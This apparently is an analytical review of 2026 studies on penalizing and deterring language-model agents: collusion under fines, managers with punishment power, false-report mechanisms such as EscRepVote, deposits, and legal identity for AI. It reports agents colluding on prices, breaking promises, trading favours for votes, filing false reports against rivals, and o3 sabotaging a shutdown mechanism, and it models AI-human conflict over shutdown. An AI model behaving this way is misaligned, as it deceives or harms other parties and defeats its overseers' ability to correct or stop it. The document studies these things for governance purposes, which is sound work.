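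Fines can fail even when the money and the information are real. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a similar pricing game in which a language model called the Warden decided on the fines. The firms ran on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, they scored 0.44 without fines, 0.39 with fines, and 0.28 after an announcement that their behaviour would be monitored. All three scores have wide, overlapping margins of error.

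The size of the fines may explain much of this failure. They generally took a few percent of profit, while about 18 percent of the unfined firms' profit came from pricing above the competitive level. A fine that small would not meet the deterrence condition even if the Warden imposed it every round. The Warden also chose its fines case by case, so the firms had no schedule to show how much they would save in fines by lowering their prices.

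The same work also shows that written prohibitions can backfire. When the researchers instructed the small model to avoid collusion, its average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90 dollars, close to the monopoly price of 1.93. Its profit score fell to 0.19, which could be mistaken for less collusion, but the firms earned less because they priced badly. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so a failed prohibition may reflect a weak model rather than a general limit of written rules.

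*Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that these interventions act on collusion while it is forming. In the Cournot market, enforcement was in place before the firms made their first decision. Firms that have already profited from dividing a market for fifty rounds might respond less to enforcement, and a regulator would usually intervene at that stage.

### Why some firms still colluded

Under enforcement, 22 of the 90 runs still ended in strong or severe collusion, even though the program had error-free data on all quantities and market shares and the firms had no private channel in which to hide an agreement. The researchers could also calculate the competitive outcome exactly because they had written the costs and the demand formula. A real authority would have to estimate costs and demand, and would probably do worse.

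The sanctions may have contributed to the remaining cases. A suspended firm produces nothing, so its rival becomes the only seller of both products. There were only 12 suspensions, so this cannot explain many of the 22 runs. The lenient threshold for relief may matter more, because a fined firm could regain good standing while concentration was still about 21 percent above the competitive benchmark.

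Some agents may also have failed to act in their own interest. A firm fined its entire profit gains nothing from the conduct that keeps the fine at that level, yet the notices show firms in this position. In round 25, one GPT-5 Mini firm faced the 100 percent rate and had completed no clean rounds towards relief. Its rival was in good standing at the time, although a firm cannot divide a market alone.

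### A manager who can punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the power to punish to one of the agents, rather than to an enforcement program with no interests of its own. Its Hierarchical Game is a public goods game in which five agents each get 20 tokens per round and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. One agent is the manager, who alone sees what each agent contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on rewards adds 3.

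An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6, so five punishment tokens are enough to make this unprofitable. The manager can therefore deter any single free-rider, but if all four workers withhold everything, it has enough tokens to deter only two of them. Like a peer punisher, the manager pays for punishments out of its own earnings.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, usually in groups of five agents running the same model. They instructed every agent to maximise its own earnings. Grok's cooperation rose from 16 percent to 100 percent once there was a manager, while Qwen's rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 percent, depending on how the group chose its manager.

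But the groups with a manager could also talk, unlike the groups they are compared with. Seyedin and colleagues also ran groups that could talk but had no manager, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Condition | Grok cooperation (%) | Qwen cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no manager (first set of runs) | 16 | 0 |
| No talk, no manager (second set of runs) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Talk, no manager | 95 | 62 |
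| Talk and a manager | 100 | 56–76 |

Almost all of Grok's improvement appeared with talk alone, and Qwen's rate with talk alone was within the range it showed with a manager. The claim that enforcement "rescues" these models is therefore much too strong.

Groups that mixed five of the six models give better evidence of the manager's effect, because their members could talk whether or not the group had a manager. With an elected manager, all the mixtures cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time. Without one, the mixture that left out Qwen still reached 99.5 percent, but the five that included it fell to between 80.5 and 90 percent. In unmanaged groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, these two models gave less and less, until they contributed almost nothing by round 20. So a manager seems to help when a group contains several potential free-riders, though each unmanaged mixture ran only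 twice.

It is unclear how managers achieved this. Seyedin and colleagues describe Grok as a manager that enforces through punishment alone. But their results list zero punishments and zero rewards in the runs where the manager and workers used different models, including the runs Grok managed. One of these groups reportedly gained 1,520 tokens over 20 rounds, although full contributions alone would have yielded at most 1,200. Its manager probably did give rewards, in which case the zeros are a recording error. Without reliable counts, the results can't show whether workers responded to punishment, to rewards or merely to the possibility of either.

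### What counts as cooperation

In the Hierarchical Game, any contribution above zero counts as cooperation, so an agent that gives 1 of its 20 tokens scores the same as one that gives all 20. Claude scored 100 percent without talk while contributing 10 tokens on average. With talk it contributed 19.9, but its score was already at the maximum. Qwen scored 62 percent with talk while contributing an average of only 5.7 tokens.

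This also explains how Qwen could cooperate more and still break its promises. The researchers flagged a message as deceptive when the agent's contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25 percent, so an agent that promises 15 tokens and gives 2 is both cooperative and deceptive. They still flagged 13 to 33 percent of Qwen's promises with managers in place, compared with about 20 percent without a manager when agents could send both public and private messages. The manager apparently did little to make Qwen's promises more reliable.

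The two sets of runs without talk or a manager should have given similar results, but for some models they differed widely. Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in one set and 55.5 percent in the other. DeepSeek's rate moved in the opposite direction, from 64 to 97 percent. Seyedin and colleagues do not explain the differences.

Small samples are a likely cause of the 40-point gap between supposedly identical conditions. The researchers report five trials per condition in one place and two to five in another. In the second set, every reported rate is a multiple of half a percent, which is what two groups of five agents would produce over 20 rounds. If one Gemini group settled on contributing and the other did not, the average would be near the middle. A difference in the prompts or a change in the model behind the commercial service could also have caused the gap. A gap this large makes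 smaller differences elsewhere in the study hard to trust.

### Salaries, secrecy and elections

Rewarding enforcers is one remedy for second-order free-riding, but Seyedin and colleagues gave the manager 5 tokens a round whether or not it punished anyone. The agents elected a manager every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages.

The table shows how often agents privately offered deals, mostly promises of rewards in exchange for votes.

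| Model | Deals per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | Deals per 100 agent-rounds, with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

When the position cost 3 tokens a round instead, deal-making declined. This is to be expected if agents try to maximise their earnings, since a salary that doesn't depend on enforcement rewards them for winning votes. Paying managers for correctly identifying free-riders might shift their effort away from winning votes, though it could also lead them to invent violations.

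Not every deal is corrupt. In one message that the researchers classify as a deal offer, Claude asks for a vote and promises to reward agents that cooperate, which a human candidate could promise in public. Groups that Claude managed also earned the most. Breaking a deal is clearer misconduct than offering one. Of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, only 18 percent were honoured, while voters broke 39 percent and managers broke 33 percent. The researchers have not yet checked their message categories against human judgement, so these counts are rough.

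Making punishment anonymous had smaller effects. In the standard game, everyone sees whom the manager punishes and why. In the anonymous version, a punished agent sees only that it has lost tokens. The share of deceptive messages rose from 0 in the standard game to 2.0 percent for Claude, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok in the anonymous version. Qwen stayed near 21 percent in both. The researchers advise caution about differences of a few points. They also report figures for Gemini and DeepSeek, although their description of this experiment lists only the other four models.

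These figures measure whether agents contribute what they said they would. They don't show whether managers abuse their power in secret. Testing that would require comparing whom managers punish in public with whom they punish in secret, and checking whether they spare agents that voted for them.

Elections rarely removed a manager. The incumbent won all 27 elections in groups whose agents all used the same model, and lost 4 of 48 in mixed groups. In all four losses, the position passed between Grok and Claude. Incumbents could vote for themselves, and the other votes were usually split among several candidates, so a manager could stay in power without majority support.

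Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of accountability. In the single-model groups, however, every challenger used the same model as the incumbent, so voters had little reason to expect a better manager. Many groups were also already cooperating almost fully, so re-electing the manager may have been sensible. A stricter test would be whether agents vote out a manager that takes bribes or punishes contributors.

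## How agents misuse an enforcement mechanism

A manager that trades favours for votes abuses power that its group gave it. Agents without such power can also misuse enforcement if they can report others. On a platform that suspends sellers after complaints, a seller can win a competitor's customers by reporting it, even if the competitor broke no rule. Rivals gain more from such complaints when the sanction does more harm to its target.

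A false report accuses an agent of a violation it did not commit. A removal is correct if the expelled agent broke the rules and wrongful otherwise. A false report can still lead to a correct removal if the accused agent committed a different violation.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated three competitive settings to see whether language model agents would file false reports and how a platform could limit the damage.

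### Marketers, chatbots and fishers

In the marketing setting, each agent writes a post for its product every round, and 64 simulated users each pick their favorite post or none. An agent's reward is the number of users who pick its post. In the chatbot setting, the software pairs agents at random each round to answer the same request, five simulated users vote on the answers, and a leaderboard shows which agents have won most. In the fishery, agents share a lake, and each earns one point for every fish it catches, up to 100 a round. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules for the three settings from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries.

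Half of the agents were non-compliant by design. Some were copies of an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, that the researchers had trained further on bad advice and insecure code, which are unrelated to reporting. Others ran on a reasoning version of the model and were prompted to win at all costs. The mildest of the three prompts did not mention enforcement, a stronger one included a hint about getting rid of competitors, and the strongest included an instruction to misuse reports. The compliant agents had either further training with the same settings or a friendly prompt with a request to report violations.

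The researchers used GPT-5 mini to identify rule-breakers from each agent's three most recent rounds, including its private reasoning. An agent with one clear violation counted as a violator for the whole run. GPT-5 mini's labels matched those of a stronger model for 81 to 89 percent of agents, but it missed 20 to 24 percent of the violators the stronger model identified. Some removals counted as wrongful may therefore have been deserved.

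Under the simplest rule, called Naive, any report removes its target for the rest of the run, and nobody checks whether the report is true.

### When a false report pays

The non-compliant agents with the extra training filed more false reports than accurate ones in the marketing and chatbot settings, but mostly accurate ones in the fishery. Nobody had trained or told them to misuse reports, yet some marketing agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting a rival because its product competed with theirs. A repeat of the experiment with another open model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern.

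The incentives partly explain the difference. If 32 marketing agents share the votes of 64 users, they average two votes each, and if half of them disappear, the rest average four, so removing any rival helps, whether or not it is honest. A chatbot faces one opponent a round however many rivals it removes, but removing them moves it up the leaderboard, and losing a strong rival makes its future matches easier. An agent gives up nothing by reporting a rival and faces no penalty, so by the deterrence condition even a tiny gain makes a report worthwhile. That would also explain why false reports were about as frequent among 64 agents as among 16, even though each removal helps less in a larger group.

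In the fishery, it matters much more whom an agent removes. The lake holds at most 3,000 fish and can replace at most 225 a round, so twenty agents could take about 11 each indefinitely. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery closes and no one earns anything more. Removing an agent that takes 100 fish a round saves almost half of the maximum regrowth, while removing one that takes 11 saves very little. A selfish fisher would still gain something from removing a restrained rival, so the incentives explain why accurate reports were more attractive there but don't rule out false ones.

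The settings also differ in what agents can see. Fishers see how much everyone caught. Marketers see only the 4 to 16 most popular posts, and chatbots see only their last opponent's answer, so careless reports in these two settings are more likely to be wrong. The judge found violations in 31 percent of the marketing agents whose transcripts the researchers checked, compared with 56 percent of chatbots and 55 percent of fishers. A random report would therefore be right more often in the fishery than in marketing, though no more often than among chatbots. But the compliant agents had the same information and filed few false reports, so poor information cannot be the whole explanation.

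### Five ways to treat a report

Ye and Steinhardt tested four mechanisms besides Naive. In the first, Checked, a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, compares the target's recent actions with the rules. Checked removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. A false accuser loses nothing when the checker rejects its report, so it can try again next round. The checker occasionally makes mistakes, so, as with repeated audits, rivals that keep reporting an innocent agent will probably get it removed eventually.

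Backfire removes the accuser when the checker rejects its report. This gets rid of habitual liars quickly, but it also removes agents that made an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejected. If the checker wrongly rejected 20 percent of accurate reports, an honest agent that filed five would have a 67 percent chance of removal.

RepVote instead keeps a reliability score for each agent. If the checker has confirmed v of its reports and rejected f of them, then

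reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's reliability to the target's suspicion total, and the checker examines the target only when this total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but after one rejected report its reliability is 1/2 and its next report cannot trigger a check alone. After each check, the target's total returns to zero and the reliability of every accuser who contributed to it changes.

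An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. Two accurate reports for every false one keep its score at 2/3 for as long as it likes. EscRepVote closes this gap by counting each new rejection more heavily than the last:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Under EscRepVote, a new agent's first rejected report lowers its score to 1/3, and the second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, it needs six confirmed reports after the first rejection, another 12 after the second and another 18 after the third. This resembles graduated sanctions applied to the accuser. Under RepVote, an agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones without its score ever falling below 2/3. It could include 42 if every rejection counted three times as much as a confirmation, without escalating, and it can include nine under EscRepVote.

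The escalation never stops, which also hurts honest agents. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if a fixed share of an agent's reports is false, its score eventually falls to zero, however small the share. The formula treats errors the same as lies, so if the checker rejects 5 percent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's score would fall below its starting value after about 107 reports. A platform that runs for years would need to let old rejections expire.

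### How well they worked

Ye and Steinhardt track two rates through each run:

correct removal rate = violators removed / all violators

wrongful removal rate = compliant agents removed / all compliant agents

They plot the first against the second as removals accumulate, and divide the area under the curve by the area that random removals would give. A result of 1 is no better than chance. If the curve is a straight line, a result of 2 means that a violator is twice as likely to be removed as a compliant agent. The table gives results for the non-compliant agents with extra training ("trained") and those with the strongest prompt ("told"), averaged over eight runs.

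| Mechanism | Marketing, trained | Marketing, told | Chatbots, trained | Chatbots, told | Fishery, trained | Fishery, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

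Naive did worse than chance in all three settings when agents were instructed to misuse reports. Even the mildest win-at-all-costs prompt lowered Naive to 0.81 in the fishery, so the trained agents' accurate reporting there does not generalize to all selfish agents. Checked helped in almost every case but failed in the fishery when agents filed many false reports.

Backfire did best against agents told to misuse reports, because every lie exposed the liar to removal. It did worst among the trained chatbots, where it removed compliant agents more readily than violators. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and agent type and never scored below 1.77. In eight of the 12, it also needed less computing for checks than Checked did. A platform that doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect would be safer with EscRepVote.

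However, these scores measure how well a mechanism picks its targets, not how many violators it catches, so removing 6 percent of violators and 2 percent of compliant agents can score the same as removing 90 percent and 30 percent. In one comparison, among marketing agents with the mildest prompt, Backfire had about the same correct removal rate as EscRepVote and roughly twice the wrongful removal rate. The scores are also noisy. When the researchers reran EscRepVote four times with the trained marketing agents, while testing different weights, it scored 3.40 instead of 2.76.

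The experiment also does not test whether penalties deter false reports. The agents' instructions mentioned only that a report could get its target banned. Agents learned who had been removed, but not who had reported whom or how the checker had ruled. They could not know that a rejected report would hurt them, so the better mechanisms worked by ignoring or expelling bad accusers. Agents that knew the rules might lie less, or lie more skilfully.

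### A population that is half dishonest

Making half the agents non-compliant is a hard test of the mechanisms because there are many false accusers, but it also makes their removals look more accurate than they might be with fewer violators. If half of all agents are violators and a mechanism removes violators 2.76 times as readily as compliant agents, about 73 percent of those it removes are guilty. If 5 percent of agents were violators and the ratio stayed the same, only about 13 percent of those removed would be guilty. The ratio would probably improve with fewer false accusers, but nobody has measured by how much.

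Reputation systems without a checker may not work at all in a population like this. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which agents rate tools and one another. Cairn limits the effect of a single rating. The worst possible rating lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, and ratings lose half their weight every three days. In simulations, agents that gave every peer the lowest rating did almost no damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly every honest agent.

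EscRepVote still worked at that point because its scores depend on the checker's rulings, not on what most agents say. This makes the checker, a language model, the weak spot, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to mislead it directly.

Agents can sometimes detect slander on their own. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports a simulation in which two colluding agents praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. Agents running on the more capable models compared public reports, discounted the false ones and cooperated less with the attackers. But there were only two attackers, and the other agents could see them defect repeatedly.

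Coordinated manipulation already occurs outside simulations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a public registry where users rate AI agents, and finds groups of linked reviewers producing feedback in bulk. Much of it seems meant to build reputations rather than damage them. After the researchers discarded the suspect reviews, 78 percent of the affected agents on one blockchain and 87 percent on another had no valid feedback left. An enforcer that removes manipulated reviews may therefore have no feedback left for judging an agent.

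### Penalties for the accuser

People have faced false accusations for much longer, and a common remedy is to penalize the accuser. Suppose removing a rival is worth 50 tokens, and a judge upholds 20 percent of false reports and 90 percent of accurate ones. A fine of 13 tokens for each rejected report makes lying slightly unprofitable. But it also costs an honest accuser an average of 1.3 tokens per report, so an agent that gains nothing personally from the removal will keep quiet. Adding a reward of 1.5 tokens for each upheld report makes honest reporting just worthwhile and keeps lying unprofitable.

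Some models rarely report violations as it is. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked alongside a peer that cheated. Two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports, and the other models did so in 0 to 20 percent. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference. The compliant chatbots in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation also overlooked obvious violations until the researchers added a reminder to consider reporting. Harsh penalties for accusers could discourage the few agents that do report violations.

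Rewards are harder to design when the rule is vague. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues consider communities such as Wikipedia, where members can honestly disagree about whether someone broke a norm. They draw on peer prediction, which rewards a report based on how it compares with other members' reports when no correct answer is available. These comparisons would be of little use if half the members coordinated their lies.

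Penalizing false accusers also requires finding them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a United States law, lets copyright owners have infringing material taken down by sending a notice. Google (2023) sued two men apparently linked to T-shirt websites, alleging that they created at least 65 accounts and sent false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to remove competing sellers from its search results. Lex Lumina, the law firm that sued on Google's behalf, says the notices cost businesses millions of dollars.

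The defendants never responded, and TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports that Google sought no money from them. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that the court barred the two men from sending false notices and opening new Google accounts. By then, their competitors had already suffered the losses. Such an order would be even harder to enforce against AI agents if an owner can register them again under a new name. Under EscRepVote, every newcomer starts with enough credibility to trigger a check.

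### Appeals

An appeal protects the accused even when nobody can find the accuser. If a first judge upholds 5 percent of false reports and an independent second judge corrects four out of five of those errors, only 1 percent of false reports lead to a lasting removal. None of the mechanisms Ye and Steinhardt tested allows an appeal, because removal is immediate, permanent and the only penalty. They suggest temporary suspensions or limits on how often an agent can act, which would do less harm when the evidence is doubtful. A milder sanction also makes a false report less valuable to a rival, though it deters real violations less.

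However, an accused agent may defend itself poorly. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave agents 365 tasks in which a message falsely blamed their finished, correct work for a later problem. The agents had evidence that supported the work but could not check the facts needed to settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. Across 14 models, the agents damaged correct work in up to 60 percent of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding the evidence in their favour.

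These accusations concerned faulty work rather than broken rules, so agents might defend themselves better in a formal appeal. But a platform should not treat an agent's confession as proof. It could send the accusation and the supporting records to the deployer, who has a stake in the outcome and can look for evidence that the agent cannot reach. The platform would also need to keep those records after removing the agent. Otherwise, a successful false report would destroy the evidence that it was false.

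## What a penalty can take from an AI agent

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulation, a removed agent stays out until the end of the run. On a real platform, its owner could start an identical agent a minute later. Removal would then take nothing from the program and only delay the owner by a minute. Whether a fine or a ban deters an AI agent therefore depends on who bears the loss and whether that loss changes what the agent does next.

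### Four conditions for deterrence

The deterrence condition compares the expected penalty with the gain from a violation. It takes for granted that the penalty falls on whoever decides whether to break the rule, which is usually true of people. With an AI agent, four other things have to hold first:

1. It has a lasting identity, so the enforcer can still find it when the penalty arrives.
2. It has something to lose, such as money, access or unfinished work.
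3. It can foresee the loss, either from an announced rule or from experience.
4. Its conduct responds to the loss it expects.

None of these requires an agent to suffer or feel fear. Garra's pricing agents responded to a penalty that they could detect only as lower profits.

The program itself also doesn't have to meet all the conditions. An owner who expects to lose money can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model. In that case the owner provides the lasting identity, the money and the foresight, and the agent provides only the conduct.

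If an owner deletes an agent as soon as it finishes a task, and an audit finds a violation the next day, a penalty can work only through the owner. While the agent is still running, a platform that catches the violation can cut off the access it needs to complete its task. For short-lived agents, a quick audit may therefore be more useful than a heavy fine.

When one of a thousand copies of a model breaks a rule, it is unclear which of them should be punished. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna is blamed whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, or transfer her money to Betty before a court can seize it, so only punishing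 both will deter them.

Arbel and colleagues conclude that shared goals must determine which AI copies are penalized as one agent. By this test, a thousand copies with identical weights are one agent if they all fill the same household's shopping basket, but a thousand agents if each saves money for a different household.

Some evidence suggests that whether a model has other copies affects how it behaves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when their prompt stated that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Deleting one of many copies may therefore be a weaker threat than deleting the last. But small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour for other reasons, as Teo found with "fee" and "points."

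An agent that re-registers under a new name keeps its model, instructions and owner, and loses only its record. An agent that expects to return under another name also expects to avoid the penalty, so foresight makes penalties less effective. Name changes don't cause this problem if the losses still reach the same account. In the seven-agent game, agents got new identification numbers every round, but a punished agent could not escape its losses because the software kept a running total of its earnings.

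An enforcer can seize money from an agent that holds its own funds, but this deters the agent only if it needs the money for something. Suppose an agent has 5,000 dollars in its account and instructions to buy 100 dollars' worth of groceries. An enforcer could take 4,900 dollars without affecting the task. The owner would mind, but the agent may not take that into account unless its training or instructions lead it to. An agent that controls its own account can also empty it before an audit.

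### Four kinds of penalty

Researchers use the word "penalty" for events that have little in common. The table shows which ones experiments with language models have used.

| Penalty | What it changes | Where experimenters used it |
|---|---|---|
| Points deducted in a prompt | A number in the text the model reads | Public goods games, contracts in *CoopEval*, simulated markets |
| Training signal | The model's weights | Agarwal and colleagues' solver and auditor |
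| Loss of access or removal | What the agent is able to do | Ye and Steinhardt's removals, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' suspensions |
| Loss to the owner | The owner's money or rights | None |

When an experimenter deducts points, the model's weights stay the same and nobody loses money. The deduction matters only if the model treats points as worth having, which depends heavily on the prompt, as GPT-4o's results suggest. An experimenter who tells an agent to maximise its points gives it something to lose. This setup is a fair stand-in for a deployer who wants an agent to make money, but a poor one for a deployer who asks only for a finished report by noon, because that agent may ignore fines altogether.

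There is less evidence on the effects of removal than one might expect from the number of removals. Ye and Steinhardt did not test whether the threat of removal made agents comply, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program imposed too few suspensions to separate the effect of suspensions from that of fines.

No experiment took anything from an agent's owner, although in practice most fines on AI agents would probably take money from owners. The selection calculation in *CoopEval* comes closest, but it only assumes that owners respond to losses by changing models.

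### Learning from sanctions

Before researchers gave such games to language models, some studied whether simpler learning agents could pick up norms by watching punishments. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let each agent see every punishment in its group, but the agents otherwise learned separately. Their agent used a classifier to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and had a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. Groups that contained this agent developed social norms.

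Public punishment is efficient in such a group because every agent that sees a sanction can learn from it. But agents that follow the group's example can enforce a useless norm as readily as a useful one, so Vinitsky and colleagues had to investigate when the norms benefited the group. They also gave the agents a built-in motivation to punish, so their result doesn't show that agents without one would punish at a loss to themselves.

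Agarwal and colleagues' more recent method penalizes language models during training. This also addresses the problem of copies, since changing the weights affects every copy that runs on them. Even if the agent that broke the rule no longer exists, its successors would behave differently.

However, only someone who controls the weights can do this. A marketplace that catches an agent running on a commercial model cannot retrain the model, but it can report the violation to the developer, who may or may not use it in training the next version. In the meantime, the agent can learn only from what stays in its working record, as Garra's agents did. If its owner clears the record, the agent loses what it learned.

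### Cheap new names

If an agent can abandon its name, no penalty attached to that name can exceed what a new identity costs. Let k be that cost, including the registration fee and whatever the agent gives up with its old name, such as a good reputation. An agent that owes a fine of F will either pay it or switch names, whichever is cheaper, so the deterrence condition becomes

p × min(F, k) ≥ g

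In the seven-player game, an agent gains 15.4 tokens from free-riding and has a 25 percent chance of being detected. To deter it, both the fine and the cost of a new identity must be at least 61.6 tokens. If a new identity costs 1 token, the expected penalty is at most 0.25 tokens, even if the official fine is a million.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), which studies communities whose members can easily leave and return under new names. Members cannot tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so they have to treat all newcomers with some distrust. Anyone who takes a new name is therefore at a disadvantage until they have earned a reputation.

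The seven-player game shows roughly how large those dues would be. A member of a fully cooperating group earns 32 tokens a round, and an agent on its own keeps 20, so each round of waiting costs a newcomer 12 tokens. To make a new name cost at least 61.6 tokens, the group must keep every newcomer out for six rounds. That deters a free-rider who plans to come back, but it also costs every honest newcomer 72 tokens. The group also loses because it has fewer contributors during the wait.

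Friedman and Resnick also considered identifiers that each person can obtain only once. For AI agents, this would require a registry that ties each agent to a person or firm, because agents are easy to copy.

### Deposits

A deposit makes a new name expensive without charging honest newcomers the same price. The owner hands over D tokens before the agent starts, and gets them back if no audit finds a violation. If an audit does find one, the owner loses the deposit. Free-riding stops being profitable when

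D ≥ g / p = 15.4 / 0.25 = 61.6

A deposit of about 62 tokens is therefore enough. A lone free-rider holds only 47.4 tokens at the end of a round, so an enforcer who waited until then could not collect the full amount. The deposit also works if the owner deletes the agent, because the enforcer already has the tokens.

One deposit can cover any number of rounds, provided an agent that loses it must leave or pay a new one. With a 25 percent chance of detection each round, an agent that always free-rides lasts four rounds on average, including the one in which an audit catches it. It gains an average of 61.6 tokens over those rounds and then loses its 62-token deposit.

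One deposit cannot cover several agents acting at once. An owner who puts ten copies of an agent into ten different groups under one deposit gains 154 tokens in a single round and can lose only 62. Each copy needs its own deposit, or the owner's total deposit must grow with the amount of business their agents do.

Honest owners give up the use of their deposit while the enforcer holds it, and they forfeit it if an audit wrongly reports their agent. If audits wrongly report 5 percent of contributors, the required deposit rises to 15.4 / 0.20, or 77 tokens, and a contributor loses an average of 3.85 tokens a round. That is still less than the 12 tokens a round it gains from a cooperating group. But an owner who cannot raise 77 tokens cannot take part, even if the agent is honest. Doubling the detection rate to 50 percent would lower the deposit to about 34 tokens with the same rate of false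 reports.

The holder of the deposits should not keep the money it confiscates, because it would then profit from penalizing violations that never happened. Paying the money to the other contributors creates a weaker version of the same problem if they can report violations, as rivals on a marketplace can.

### Finding the agent responsible

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should punish AI agents or only the people behind them. Arbel and colleagues want the law to punish both. They begin with what they call thin identity, which ties everything an agent does to a human owner. A court needs that link before it can ask whether the owner did anything wrong.

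They next argue that holding owners responsible will not be enough. Some owners will be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. Even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes, because constant supervision would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They compare relying on owner liability alone to a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable for murders committed by its employees.

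This premise is weaker for owners who must pay for harm whether or not they were careless. They have a reason to choose a safer agent or use the agent less, even if they can't predict any particular decision it will make. The premise is strongest where no solvent owner can be held liable.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can deter agents directly, because agents pursue goals and adapt when an option becomes less rewarding. Their online simulation lets readers watch language models respond to changing legal incentives. The experiments on sanctions give a more mixed picture, since most of the models in Bin Tareaf's benchmark got even a simple choice about their own payoff wrong. At least for now, each model needs to be tested to see whether it responds to a penalty.

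If agents do respond to penalties, a court must still know which programs share a goal, or it will punish one agent for what another did. Arbel and colleagues call this thick identity. The court cannot learn this by counting programs, because an agent may start seventeen copies of itself, consult another company's model and shut down half the group before anyone notices a problem.

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, and the AI manager that holds the main key could give other programs limited permissions, such as spending up to 100 dollars. Anything a program did with the A-corp's certificate would legally be the A-corp's own act, so the company could not escape a fine by blaming one of its programs.

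A manager that needs the company's money for its goals would then have a reason to share control only with programs with the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act as coherent agents, so courts would not have to work out how many programs each one contains.

The idea is clever because a court can seize a company's money without understanding the software. But it works only if A-corps are harder to replace than programs. Arbel and colleagues expect the expense of registering and funding each one to discourage owners from creating thousands. That expense is again the cost k of a new identity, so each A-corp would need enough capital to make abandoning it expensive.

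### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what could deter future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals conflict with their owners'. A company has a strong incentive to shut down or retrain such a system, and the law lets it do so. The system therefore already expects to lose everything, so the threat of a fine adds no deterrent. They cite the economist George Stigler's similar point that capital punishment leaves no room for a heavier penalty.

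One model treats conflict between people and an AI system as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the system. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

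Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides could then gain from trade, which an attack would end. With their numbers, trade must be worth more than 2,000 to each side for holding back to be the best reply to an opponent that holds back. Attacking would still be the best reply to an attacker, so trade would make peace possible but not guarantee it. The two sides would also need some reason to trust each other, and Salib and Goldstein hope that many small contracts would build that trust.

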